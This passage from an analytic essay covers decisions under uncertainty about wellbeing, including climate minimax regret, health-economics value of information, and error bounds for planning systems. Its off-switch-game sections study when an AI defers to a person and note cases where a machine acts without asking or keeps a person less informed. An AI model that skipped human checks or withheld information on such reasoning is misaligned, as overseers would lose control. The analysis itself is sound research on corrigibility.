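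With middle values for the costs of cuts and damage, a policy designed for a 2 percent rate and one of the more sensitive climate models had the smallest maximum regret, 0.273. Making no cuts had a maximum regret of 44.2. DeCanio and colleagues repeated the calculation for nine combinations of the two cost parameters. The chosen policy was designed for a 2 percent rate every time, and its maximum regret was between 0.172 and 0.478. Even if the most sensitive of the six models was correct, warming would peak below 2°C in seven of the nine cases. The other two were among the three cases with the most expensive cuts.

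The rule favors a low rate because using too high a rate causes much more regret than using too low a rate. If the model behind the chosen policy is correct, planners who use a 7 percent rate when 1 percent is right have a regret of 4.70, compared with 0.28 if they use 1 percent when 7 percent is right.

This also makes the result sensitive to the lowest discount rate on the list. If 1 percent is left out and the result is recalculated from the published regrets for the middle case, the policy designed for 3 percent has the smallest maximum regret, about 0.13. The same policy is chosen if 1 percent stays on the list but regrets at that rate count for a tenth as much. Some rescaling like this is hard to rule out, because the present value of world output is much larger at a low discount rate, so a percentage point of it represents a different amount at each rate. DeCanio and colleagues chose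 1 percent as the lowest rate partly because their optimisation problem has no solution at zero, a rate that some economists have defended.

Chernoff's objection is weaker here. The best policy for every state is already on the list, so adding another path of cuts could not increase the regret of the existing ones. The new path could change the choice only by having a smaller maximum regret itself.

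### How far a discount rate resembles a wellbeing measure

The study is evidence that one can apply a cautious rule to factual and normative doubts together. But a discount rate is not a wellbeing measure, and it mixes several kinds of uncertainty. DeCanio and colleagues explain this with the Ramsey formula:

δ = ρ + η · g

Here δ is the discount rate and g is the growth rate of consumption, which is a fact about the future. The planner discounts the wellbeing of future people at rate ρ just because they live later. This rate belongs to the social welfare function, W, because it concerns how much people's wellbeing counts rather than how well off they are. The parameter η is how quickly an extra unit of consumption loses value as people become richer. It depends partly on the measure of wellbeing, since a richer person may get less wellbeing from the extra unit, and partly on W, since a planner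 may also care more about gains to the worse off.

The same discount rate can therefore reflect different views. A planner with ρ at 3 percent, η at 1 and growth at 1 percent would use a rate of 4 percent. So would a planner who gave all generations equal weight but set η at 2 and expected growth of 2 percent. Much of the dispute between the economists William Nordhaus and Nicholas Stern was about ρ, which Nordhaus set at 3 percent and Stern at 0.1 percent, and data on growth would not have settled that part.

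Combining the three numbers also hides connections between the uncertainties. Faster growth would raise the discount rate through g, but it could also change emissions and the damage they cause. The study pairs each discount rate with the same baseline emissions, so it leaves out this dependence.

The study also does not measure individual wellbeing. It treats costs and damage as losses of world output, and the discount rate determines only how much a loss counts at each date. The same loss of output counts equally whether it falls on a rich country or a poor one. Manski (2026), in *Credible Climate Planning Under Uncertainty*, calls this "a strong concern" about the work, since the convention ignores how personal welfare is distributed. A closer test of measure uncertainty would compare, for example, the income and health of everyone affected by each policy on several measures. It would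 then need a common unit, a problem the study largely avoids by expressing every cost as a share of output.

DeCanio and colleagues give a political argument for minimising maximum regret when people disagree about values. If each person believes in a different combination of model and discount rate, the rule limits how far the policy can be from what anyone considers best. They suggest that people with incompatible values might therefore accept it. But the rule ignores how many people hold each view, so one person who favoured a 1 percent rate would have as much influence as a million. It also gives the most influence to the views under which mistakes are largest, and people who favour a 7 percent rate might not accept that as neutral.

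### Whether to fear a wrong measure more than bad luck

None of this shows that doubt about the measure deserves more caution than doubt about outcomes. We can compare the two by imagining that a hospital will use one of the two actions from the start of this section for 10,000 patients. The first gives every patient an outcome worth 5 on H and 2 on D. With the second, a separate coin toss decides each patient's outcome, so about half get 5 on both measures and about half get 2 on both.

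| Rule | Measure uncertain | Coin for each patient | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 3.5 | 3.5 | Neither |
| Average of square roots on each measure | 1.83 | 1.83 | Neither |
| Worst measure, averaging over the coins | 2 | 3.5 | Coins |
| Fleurbaey's equivalent level | 3.5 | about 3.33 | Measure uncertain |

Concern for the worse off therefore doesn't imply special caution about measures. The prioritarian who weights first is indifferent, because each patient has an even chance of 5 or 2 in either case. Fleurbaey's criterion even favors the action whose value is in doubt, because that action leaves all the patients equally well off on either measure.

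Someone who maximises the average already counts the full loss from a wrong measure, which, unlike bad luck with the coins, would affect all 10,000 patients. The fact that the losses would occur together gives her a further reason for caution only if one large loss is worse than many separate losses of the same total size. That could be true if the loss threatened to destroy a society, but it is harder to believe about a hospital's choice of treatment.

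Another reason for caution is that there is so little evidence on which to base credences in theories of wellbeing. Bradley argued that nobody has to form a precise probability if the evidence doesn't supply one, and this seems at least as true of H and D as of a new treatment. If a person can't say whether her credence in H should be 0.3 or 0.7, A's average score in the worked example lies between 2.9 and 4.1, and this range does not favor B over A. Even if she accepts Bradley's point, she needs a further argument for pessimism to justify assuming the lowest credence.

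Disliking measure uncertainty can also lead to odd choices. Suppose one treatment is worth 10 on H and 0 on D, and another is worth 0 on H and 10 on D. A cautious doctor with a single patient might toss a coin between them, because the expected value is then 5 on either measure. But once the coin selects a treatment, she has the same reason to toss it again. If she accepted Riedener's conditions, she would have no reason to toss it at all, because his condition on mixtures implies that a toss between two equally good treatments is exactly as good as either. The same objection applies to people who toss a coin before betting on an urn with an unknown ratio, so it counts against caution toward either kind of uncertainty.

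With many patients, the doctor could hedge without a coin by giving each treatment to half of them. Whichever measure is correct, half the patients would then get 10, and her largest regret would be an average of 5 per patient instead of 10. Here caution changes what actually happens. But half the patients would certainly be at 0, and nobody would know which half. If she gave everyone the same treatment, the expected number of patients at 0 would be the same, but there would be an even chance that nobody was at 0.

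The argument for hedging is stronger when the doubt reflects disagreement between patients. If half of them care most about how they feel and half about getting what they want, the hospital can ask each patient and give her the treatment that is better by her own standard. This respects patients' views without requiring the hospital to have any special dislike of uncertainty. Individual treatment isn't possible when everyone must share one choice, such as a limit on carbon emissions. In that case, a rule like minimax regret might serve as a compromise between people, even if no single person has reason to follow it.

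## Which uncertainty is worth reducing

Before hedging between measures or settling on a compromise, a hospital could try to find out more. This is worth doing only if what it learns might change its choice. Decision theorists define the value of information as the expected gain from choosing after learning something rather than before. If Z is what the hospital would learn, and V(a | Z) is the score of action a once it knows Z, then

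value of learning Z = E[ max over a of V(a | Z) ] − max over a of V(a)

The expected value of learning Z is never negative for someone who maximises expected value, because she can always ignore what she learns. It is also the most she should give up to learn Z.

### What each answer is worth

In the worked example, the measure and the success probability are again independent, and A has the higher average score, 3.5. The table shows what the decision-maker could expect if she learned more before choosing.

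| What she learns | What she then chooses | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A | 3.5 | 0 |
| The correct measure | A on H (5), B on D (3) | 4 | 0.5 |
| A's success probability | B if it is 0.3 (3), A if it is 0.7 (4.9) | 3.95 | 0.45 |
| Both | A on H (3 or 7), B on D (3) | 4 | 0.5 |

Learning both answers is worth less than the sum of the gains from learning each alone. If H is correct, A is at least as good as B at either success probability, and if D is correct, B is better at either. So once she knows the measure, learning the success probability can't improve her choice. If she learns the probability first, learning the measure can still help. She will choose A if the probability is 0.7, and learning that D is correct would then lead her to switch to B and gain 0.2. The probability is 0.7 and D is correct a quarter of the time, so learning the measure second adds 0.05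 on average.

Two answers can also be worth more together than separately. Suppose B gives 5 for certain instead of 3. Learning only the measure is worth nothing, because A ties with B if H is correct and does worse if D is correct. Learning only the success probability is also worth nothing, because A would still score at most 4.9. But someone who learned both would switch to A if H were correct and the probability were 0.7, gaining 2 points. This would happen a quarter of the time, so the two answers together are worth 0.5, though an analyst who valued each piece of research by itself would fund neither.

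The figures depend on the exchange rate between H and D. In the original example, every gain in the table comes from cases where D is correct, so if points on D counted double, all three gains would double. The figures also depend on whether the two uncertainties are independent. If A succeeds with probability 0.7 when H is correct and 0.3 when D is correct, a study of the success rate would also show which measure is correct, and would be worth 0.9. If these probabilities were swapped, the study would be worth nothing, because B would be at least as good as A in both cases.

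Real studies only estimate a success rate. If the decision-maker could watch A being tried on one other patient, a failure would lower A's score to 2.94, just below B's, and she would switch to B. Seeing that one result would be worth only 0.03 points. A trial with 20 patients would be worth about 0.41 points, most of the 0.45 available from knowing the rate exactly. Its results could guide the treatment of everyone with the condition, so for 10,000 future patients the trial would be worth about 4,100 points.

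### Calculations in health economics

Health economists use this method to decide which research to fund. They usually measure benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which multiply each year of life by a weight for its quality. The weight is 1 for full health and 0 for being dead. To calculate a treatment's net benefit in money, they multiply the QALYs it adds by the amount the health system will pay for one, then subtract the extra cost.

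The analyst gives each uncertain input a probability distribution, including the clinical probabilities and the quality-of-life weights. A computer draws a value for every input, thousands of times, and calculates each treatment's net benefit for each draw. To find the value of resolving all the uncertainty, the analyst takes the net benefit of the best treatment in each draw, averages these across the draws, and subtracts the average net benefit of the treatment that is best on average.

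To estimate the value of learning one group of inputs, such as the weights, the analyst fixes that group at one set of values, averages over the other inputs and picks the best treatment, then repeats this for other values. *Probabilistic threshold analysis by pairwise stochastic approximation for decision-making under uncertainty* gives the formal definition, which is the formula above with Z as the chosen group. *Methods to Quantify the Importance of Parameters for Model Updating* explains that learning about a group tends to be worth more if its true values are very uncertain and strongly affect the net benefit.

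Grustam, Buyukkaramikli and colleagues (2019), in *Value of information analysis in telehealth for chronic heart failure management*, applied the method to a choice between three kinds of care for heart failure patients in the Netherlands, which were remote monitoring through devices at home, telephone support from nurses, and usual care. They simulated patients moving between four classes of severity or dying over 20 years, and valued a QALY at €20,000. From 2,500 simulations, they estimated that resolving the uncertainty in every input would be worth more than €4.5 billion for all Dutch patients over 20 years, or about €1,600 per patient. For patients in the most severe class, the value was about €590 million.

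Only better estimates of the probabilities of moving between classes or dying would have helped in choosing a treatment, not better estimates of the quality-of-life weights, the costs or the number of hospital stays. One likely reason the weights didn't matter is that a patient in a given class had the same weight under all three treatments, so an error in a weight affected all of them.

The total of €4.5 billion may be too high. The formula multiplies the value per patient by the number of new patients each year, but the study's patient numbers, which rise from 160,000 in 2018 to 255,000 in 2037, seem to include everyone living with heart failure. Someone who survived for five years would then be counted five times. This overcounting would not change which inputs matter most.

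Other studies have found a larger role for the weights. *Cost-effectiveness of early intervention in psychosis in Latin America*, a study of services in Chile, put the value of resolving all the uncertainty at about £1,374 per person. Estimates of the programme's effectiveness and the weight for people in remission influenced this figure most, although a more detailed breakdown in the same study lists costs and effectiveness instead.

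In *Early economic evaluation of chelation therapy in kidney transplant recipients*, resolving all the uncertainty was worth €5,081 per patient, and resolving uncertainty about the clinical probabilities alone was worth €4,542. Once those probabilities were known, resolving everything else, including the weights, would therefore be worth only €539 more per patient.

These calculations cover only part of the uncertainty about the measure. In the Dutch study, trial patients described their health in a questionnaire, and a published Dutch scoring system turned their answers into weights. The distributions describe how precisely the study estimated those weights. Grustam and colleagues set aside what they call methodological uncertainty, which includes normative disagreement about how to value health gains. They recommend handling it by having every analysis follow the same fixed list of choices.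 That makes studies comparable, but it also means nobody calculates the value of choosing a better measure.

### New weights for the same treatments

A recent change in England shows how much the choice of weights can matter. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on which treatments to fund, had long used weights from a 1993 survey of the British public. These were based on a questionnaire that asks about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression, with three possible answers to each question. A newer version allows five answers, and researchers have published new UK weights for it.

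Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo (2026), in *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*, tested how the switch would affect 39 past decisions. They converted the quality-of-life values in each economic model to the new system and left every other input unchanged, including the evidence on survival and disease progression.

| Type of treatment | Decisions | Mean change in QALYs gained | Mean change in cost per QALY |
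|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 17 | +12.5% | −11.1% |
| Other conditions, no effect on survival | 11 | −37.5% | +61.4% |

In the other 11 decisions, the treatments extended life in conditions other than cancer. Seven became more cost-effective and four became less so.

The results split this way because the new weights are higher for poor health and closer together. Suppose the weight for a severe condition rises from 0.2 to 0.4 and the weight for a mild one rises from 0.8 to 0.85. An extra year of life with the severe condition is now worth 0.4 QALYs instead of 0.2, so drugs that extend life look better. But a drug that turns the severe condition into the mild one for a year now gains 0.45 QALYs instead of 0.6. Some pairs of health states also change order between the two systems.

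NICE cautions that the estimate for treatments with no effect on survival comes from a small sample. Most of these treatments gained very few QALYs, so even a small price cut could greatly reduce their cost per QALY. NICE does not expect patients to lose much access to them. *EQ-5D population norms for England* reports that NICE adopted the new weights on 27 August 2026.

Lamb (2026), in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, is less confident, reporting that patients could lose access to some medicines. This finding comes from a review of 71 appraisals by the trade body of the British pharmaceutical industry, which has a financial interest in the outcome and for which Lamb writes.

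The Dutch and English studies are compatible because they concern different treatments, and because small errors in one set of weights can be harmless even if replacing the whole set would not be. *Choice and impact of EQ-5D-5L value set in cost-utility analyses* uses two multinational trials to compare the two kinds of uncertainty directly. Switching between countries' weights changed the estimated gain in quality of life by 0.013 in one trial and 0.008 in the other. Switching between methods of filling in missing data, with the weights held fixed, changed it by only 0.004 and 0.003.

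Some of the uncertainty about weights is factual, and a larger or more recent survey would reduce it by measuring more accurately what the public prefers. According to Biz and colleagues, the old and new weights also differ because researchers used different methods to ask people about health states and to model their answers. Surveying more people would not show which method is right, or whether the weights should come from the public or from people who live with the conditions.

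### Doubt that no observation could settle

Learning whether H or D is correct was worth 0.5 in the worked example, slightly more than learning the success probability. But nobody can run a trial to find out whether felt experience or satisfied preferences make a life go well. If no observation could be evidence for H or D, only their average can affect the decision-maker's choices, as with the agent whose values depended on a coin toss it could never see.

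*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a well-known result about artificial agents that can never learn more about their reward function. The hospital should then spend its research budget on the success rate, even though knowing the measure would be worth more.

This argument assumes that only observations can change the decision-maker's credences. But people also change their minds about what is good for them through reflection and argument. A patient who thinks carefully about the drug that would keep him content but unable to finish his book might come to doubt that contentment is all that matters. We could count this reflection as learning and calculate its value in the same way.

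A is better than B only while the credence in H is above one third. Suppose the hospital's ethics committee debates the two measures, and its credence in H is equally likely to end at 0.4 or 0.6. The debate is worth nothing, because the committee will choose A either way. Now suppose its credence is equally likely to end at 0.2 or 0.8. If it ends at 0.2, the committee will choose B, which then scores 0.4 more than A, so the debate is worth 0.2 on average.

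The calculation assumes that the debate moves people towards the truth. If the committee is as likely to end at 0.2 when H is correct as when D is correct, acting on the result would lower the average score from 3.5 to 3.25. A committee that is less than about 56 percent sure that its debates move people towards the truth should therefore ignore the result of this one. No event would show whether its past debates reached the right answer, but the committee could check whether people who start with different views converge, and whether they still agree a year later. Such agreement would be weak evidence, since people can also converge on a mistake.

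Reflection also takes time. The hospital can start with A and keep thinking if it can switch treatments later, but not if the decision is irreversible.

### Letting someone who knows more decide

A machine that is unsure what people want could learn from someone who knows. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, a machine is considering an action worth U to a person. It can act without asking, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or wait and let the person decide whether it goes ahead. The machine's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it is unsure what U is. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes explicit that the person knows U but can't simply describe it to the machine.

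If she chooses rationally, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. The machine's gain from waiting is therefore

Δ = E[ max(U, 0) ] − max( E[U], 0 )

This is the value of learning whether U is positive. It is never negative, and it is above zero if the machine thinks the action could be good or bad. Even a machine that is almost sure the action is good has some reason to leave the off switch working, although that reason weakens as its confidence grows.

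Suppose the person knows which measure is correct, the machine doesn't, and both think A has a 0.5 chance of success. Switching the machine off leads to B. Relative to B, A is worth 2 if H is correct and −1 if D is correct. The expected value is 0.5 if the machine acts and 1 if it waits, because the person will switch it off if D is correct. Waiting therefore adds 0.5, the same as the value of learning the measure in the first table.

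The gain depends on the person choosing well. If she presses the switch at random, waiting is never better than both of the machine's other options. Suppose she allows A 70 percent of the time when it is good and stops it 60 percent of the time when it is bad. Waiting is then worth 0.5 × 0.7 × 2 − 0.5 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.5, the same as acting. If she made more mistakes, the machine would do better to ignore her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off switch.

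The person must also know something that the machine doesn't. If she is as unsure about H and D as the machine is, she will always allow A, and the machine gains nothing by waiting. The game therefore gives a machine a reason to defer to her about what she wants, which she usually knows best, but not about whether getting it is good for her, unless she has better evidence than the machine does. The machine also loses nothing by waiting, however, and if it keeps its off switch, people who later change their minds for good reasons can act on what they have learned.

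### When the machine knows more about outcomes

Deference can also make sense when the machine knows the person's values exactly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the person may know a fact about the world that the machine doesn't, and that without this fact the machine might choose something she knows would be disastrous. But a capable machine may often know more about outcomes than the person does, and their game leaves this out.

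*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) extends the game so that each side sees only part of the situation. The machine and the person still have the same goal, the person is rational, and there is no penalty for asking her. Garber and colleagues prove that the machine can always wait without any loss if its observations add nothing to the person's, even if neither of them knows everything. They also prove that the machine never needs to wait if her observations add nothing to its own.

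When the person and the machine each know something the other doesn't, the best policy can require the machine to act without asking. In the main example, a person wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the machine knows whether its code was written for 1.0 or 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

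| Person's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always asks, the person does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 7/4 if the machine runs legacy code immediately and asks only about modern code, although it then sometimes runs legacy code on version 2.0, which the person would have stopped if she had known everything.

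Both sides' knowledge is factual here, but the result would be the same if the rows stood for two measures of wellbeing and the person knew which was correct. Her better knowledge of values would not by itself make always asking her the machine's best policy.

The policy works partly because she can infer something from being asked. If the machine asks only about modern code, she knows the code is modern whenever it asks. The same effect appears in the version of the worked example where B is worth 5, if the person knows the measure and the machine knows the success probability. If the machine always waits, they can expect only 5. If it switches itself off when the probability is 0.3 and waits when it is 0.7, she knows the probability is 0.7 whenever it waits. She can then allow A if H is correct, which raises their average to 5.5.

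Garber and colleagues show that giving the person more information can make the machine defer less. In another example, the computer is equally likely to run version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is equally likely to be either of two kinds.

| Person's system | Code for 1.0 and 2.0 | Code for 1.1 and 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the person can see only the first digit of the version number, the machine's best policy is to ask about both kinds of code, which gives an average payoff of 1. If she can see the whole number, she and the machine can avoid the payoff of −5 and run the code in every other case. This requires the machine to run the code for 1.0 and 2.0 without asking, so that she knows any question is about the other kind. The average payoff rises to 4/3, but the machine asks less often. Garber and colleagues also give a case in which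 a machine that knows less asks less.

If the machine has enough possible messages to report every observation, it can always wait without loss. With fewer messages, this is no longer guaranteed, and adding a single one can turn a machine that always waits into one that almost never does. Giving the person more information never lowers the best achievable average outcome, provided she understands what the machine's questions reveal. If she ignores this, extra information can make both of them worse off, and a machine trying to help her could have a reason to keep her less informed.

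Requiring the machine to ask every time would lose 3/4 of a point on average in the first file-deletion example. But all these results assume that the machine's goals exactly match the person's. A designer who is not sure of this might accept the loss, because a machine with the wrong goals would also find cases where not asking serves its goals better.

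## Error bounds for systems that plan over many steps

The machines in the off-switch games make a single decision. A system that runs a hospital's treatment programme for years makes many, and each one affects the situation in which it makes the next. If it misjudges the chance that patients relapse, its forecasts can get further from the truth with every step, whereas misjudging the value of a healthy year puts each year's score off by the same amount, so the total error grows only in proportion to the number of years.

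### Markov decision processes

The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process. At each step the system is in some state s and takes an action a. It receives a reward R(s,a), which measures how good that step is, and moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a). A policy specifies what to do in each state. Its value is the expected sum of its rewards, with the reward t steps ahead multiplied by gᵗ. The discount factor g lies between 0 and 1, and a g of 0.9 corresponds to a discount rate of about 11 percent per step. If every reward is between 0 and 1, no policy can have a value greater than 1 + g + g² + … = 1/(1 − g), which is 10 when g is 0.9.

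The rewards represent the wellbeing measure and the social welfare function, and the transition probabilities represent the outcome distribution. A policy's value is linear in the rewards and equals the sum of d(s) · R(s) over all states, where R(s) is the reward in state s and d(s) is the expected number of visits to s, with later visits discounted. An error in one state's reward doesn't change d(s) for any state, but an error in the transition probabilities does, and it compounds because the chance of still being well after ten years is the product of ten yearly chances.

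Suppose a patient gets a reward of 1 for each year she is well, and 0 every year after a relapse. She will never relapse, so with a yearly discount factor of 0.9 her treatment is worth 10. A model that undervalues each good year by 0.01 puts it at 9.9. A model with the right rewards but a false 1 percent chance of relapse each year puts it at 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.99), or about 9.17. The second error is about eight times as large, because a predicted relapse also removes the reward from all later years.

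### How the two errors grow

A result called the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, turns this into a general bound. Let e_R be the largest error in any reward. For each state and action, add up the absolute errors in the probabilities of all the next states, and let e_T be the largest such total. If V is a policy's true value and V̂ its value in the model, then in any state

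V − V̂ = (R − R̂) + g Σ (P − P̂) · V + g Σ P̂ · (V − V̂)

where the sums run over the next states. The first term is at most e_R. In the second, the model has put at most e_T/2 of the probability in the wrong place, since every excess in one state matches a shortfall in others. The values of two states differ by at most 1/(1 − g), so this term is at most g · e_T / 2(1 − g). The third is at most g times the largest gap between V and V̂ in any state. Solving for that largest gap gives

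|V − V̂| ≤ e_R / (1 − g) + g · e_T / 2(1 − g)²

*Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) gives the same constants for rewards with any upper limit, which multiplies the second term.

The bound becomes loose when g is close to 1. As Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out, the derivation lets the model misplace a fresh e_T/2 of the probability at every step, and over many steps this can add up to more than all of it. They instead track how much the true and predicted distributions still overlap after t steps, which is at least (1 − e_T/2)ᵗ. This leads to an exact worst case:

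1/(1 − g) − (1 − e_R) / (1 − g(1 − e_T/2))

The patient above is an example. The table compares a reward error of 0.01 with a transition error of 0.02. A transition error of that size misplaces 1 percent of the probability at each step.

| g | Highest possible value | Effect of reward error | Effect of transition error, standard bound | Effect of transition error, exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
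| 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.2 | 3.8 | 3.19 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1 | 99 | 49.7 |

For small errors, the standard bound is the best possible linear approximation, so the squared term is not an artefact of the proof. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that improvements must come from how developers train their models rather than from a closer analysis of the errors.

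*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes from the lemma that reward error is not severe compared with transition error. That is true of errors of equal size, but uncertainty about how to measure wellbeing can produce a reward error much larger than 0.01. If we divide the values in the worked example by 10, success is worth 1 on H and 0.4 on D, a difference of 0.6. A reward error of that size at every step can change a policy's value by 6 out of 10 when g is 0.9. A transition model would have to misplace about 17 percent of the probability at every step to change the value by as much.

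The lemma compares one policy's value in two models, whereas a planner wants to know how much it loses by choosing a policy in the wrong model. Let π* be the policy that is truly best and π̂ the one that looks best in the model. Then

V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ [V(π*) − V̂(π*)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)]

because V̂(π̂) is at least as high as V̂(π*). The loss is therefore at most twice the bound for a single policy. It can be much smaller. Adding 0.01 to every reward changes every policy's value by 0.1 when g is 0.9, but the best policy stays the same.

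### An AI system that makes decisions for a society

Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, use this framework to ask when an AI system could be trusted with decisions such as setting tax rates and public spending. They want a guarantee before the system acts, since a society could not safely test whether it can be trusted by letting it experiment.

Their "social Markov decision process" replaces the reward with the wellbeing of N people. Person i has utility u_i(s) in state s, and a power mean combines the utilities:

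W_q(s) = ( (1/N) Σᵢ u_i(s)^q )^(1/q)

When q is 1, this measure is average wellbeing, and as q falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the wellbeing of the worst-off person. When q is one half, it is the equivalent level that Fleurbaey's criterion uses for the square-root rule. Unless q is 1 or at either extreme, the measure requires a meaningful zero for wellbeing, as prioritarian rankings generally do.

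The reward for an action is the expected value of W_q in the next state. A policy's value is its expected future social welfare, discounted by g. Berdoz and Wattenhofer call a system aligned if it always takes actions that maximise this value. They assume that the population, its preferences and the welfare function stay the same over time, which excludes cases like Bob's, where the system changes what someone wants.

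The system knows neither the true transition probabilities nor everyone's utilities. It has a world model, p̂, and can put questions to n assessors drawn at random from the population. To estimate the reward for an action, it simulates K next states, asks the assessors how well off they would be in each, and averages the results:

r̂(s,a) = (1/K) Σₖ W_q(sᵏ; n assessors)

To plan, it builds a tree of possible futures. With no steps left, every action scores 0. With h steps left, an action's score is

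Q̂ʰ(s,a) = r̂(s,a) + g · (average over C simulated next states of the best Q̂ʰ⁻¹ available there)

The system looks H steps ahead and takes the action with the highest score. This method adapts an earlier algorithm by Kearns, Mansour and Ng, which assumed that the transition probabilities and rewards were known.

A policy is "probably approximately aligned", with tolerance ε and failure probability δ, if from any given state its expected future welfare is within ε of the best possible with probability at least 1 − δ. The failure probability allows for unlucky draws of assessors and simulated outcomes. More assessors and more simulations make such draws rarer, but they do nothing about errors in the world model. The existence theorem therefore puts a condition on the model. For each state and action, it measures the divergence between the true distribution p and the model's,

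D(p‖p̂) = Σ p(s′) · ln( p(s′) / p̂(s′) )

If the gap between the highest and lowest possible utility is ΔU, and the largest divergence over all states and actions is below

ε²(1 − g)⁶ / (8 · ΔU²)

then a probably approximately aligned policy exists for any δ above 0, and the planning algorithm is one if K, C, H and n are large enough. The numbers it needs do not depend on how many states are possible. The theorem leaves out the rule that looks only at the worst-off person, because a sample of assessors may miss her, with a probability of up to 1 − n/N.

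Suppose utilities lie between bounds one unit apart and g is 0.9, so that total future welfare has a range of 10. With a tolerance of 1, a tenth of that range, the divergence must be below 0.000000125. For an event with a true probability of 50 percent, the model's forecast must be between about 49.975 and 50.025 percent. Estimating a frequency with a typical error of 0.025 percentage points takes about four million observations, and the model has to be this accurate for every action in every state. If it assigns zero probability to any outcome that could happen, the divergence is infinite and the condition fails.

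The condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. By Pinsker's inequality, a model with divergence D misplaces at most √(D/2) of the probability. Together with the simulation lemma, adapted to rewards that depend on the next state, this limits the planning loss to √(2D) · ΔU/(1 − g)², plus a sampling error that we can make as small as we like with more simulations and assessors. With the same numbers, the divergence then only has to be below 5 in 100,000, a condition 400 times weaker. The forecast for the even-chance event could be off by half a percentage point, and about 10,000 observations would be enough. Collecting that many is feasible for a common medical treatment but hard to imagine for every tax policy in every economic situation.

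Even with a perfect world model, the algorithm would be impractical. With two available actions, a plain average and a failure probability of 5 percent, the theorem's formulas give a planning depth of 64 steps and about 740 million simulated outcomes for each reward. In a country of ten million people, more than 99 percent would have to serve as assessors. The number of states in the tree would have about 700 digits. These numbers, too, are sufficient but may not be necessary, and Berdoz and Wattenhofer hope that later work will find more efficient algorithms. They think it unlikely that such policies could become the main way to make social decisions.

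### Safe policies

They therefore propose a weaker standard. A policy is "safe" at level ω if, with high probability, every action it might take leads to states from which the best available policy could still achieve an expected future welfare of at least ω. Such a policy avoids actions that bring short-term gains but put that level of future welfare out of reach.

Any system's policy can be made safe by blocking some of its actions, even if nobody understands how the system works. An action passes if

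Q̂(s,a) ≥ gω + U_max + α

where U_max is the highest possible utility and α is a margin for errors in the model and the samples. The immediate reward cannot exceed U_max, so an action that passes must owe at least gω of its score to the future. If no action passes, the system stops.

This guarantee still holds when the world model is poor, but the margin is wider. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1, g is 0.9 and ω is 5, half the maximum. Even with no sampling error, a divergence above about 0.001 makes α so large that no action could pass, however good. That limit is still about 8,000 times as large as the one in the existence theorem.

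Safety in this sense is a poor guide to how well people will live. A government that kept a good future available but never pursued it would count as safe at every step. Stopping is also harmless only if someone else can take over the decisions, because stopping is itself a choice with consequences, as when a hospital stops treating patients.

### What the assessors report

Berdoz and Wattenhofer's estimate uses the assessors' true utilities, so the only error in its wellbeing numbers comes from asking some people instead of everyone. That error disappears when n equals N, but asking everyone would not remove doubt about how to measure wellbeing. If assessors report how they would feel in each state, and D is correct rather than H, asking more of them gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

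If the measure may be wrong by up to e at each step, the bound on planning loss grows by 2e/(1 − g). With g at 0.9 and a tolerance of 1, the measure would have to be accurate to within a twentieth of its range, even with a perfect world model and the whole population as assessors. In the rescaled worked example, the mean measure assigns success a value of 0.7, which is 0.3 away from both H and D, so the guarantee allows a loss of 6 out of a possible 10.

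The assessors must also be able to judge a whole state of society, including parts of it they have never seen, and they must answer honestly. Suppose two people rate option X at 0.6 and option Y at 0.5, and a third rates X at 0.5 and Y at 0.6. X has the higher average, but Y wins if the third person reports 0 for X and 1 for Y. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study procedures under which nobody gains by misreporting. One procedure picks a person at random and follows her preferences. Another holds a separate vote on each question and counts only which option people prefer. Both remove the reward for exaggeration, but the vote does so by discarding how much people care, which an average of wellbeing needs.

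### Planning for the worst case

Another approach is to give up on a single model and plan for a set of them. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describe this as a game in which the system chooses actions and an adversary called nature chooses transition probabilities from an uncertainty set. It applies the worst-case rule at every step. If the rewards are uncertain too, the score of an action is

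Q(s,a) = min R(s,a) + g · min Σ P(s′|s,a) · V(s′)

where each minimum is over its own uncertainty set. If the true model lies in the set, a policy's robust value is a lower bound on its true value, as *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025) notes for uncertain transitions.

The formula works one step at a time because it assumes that which transition probabilities hold in one state does not restrict which can hold in others. This property, called rectangularity, makes planning much easier but can make the plans too pessimistic. The health ministry whose vaccine works in carriers of exactly one of two gene variants would have to plan as if the vaccine might fail in both groups.

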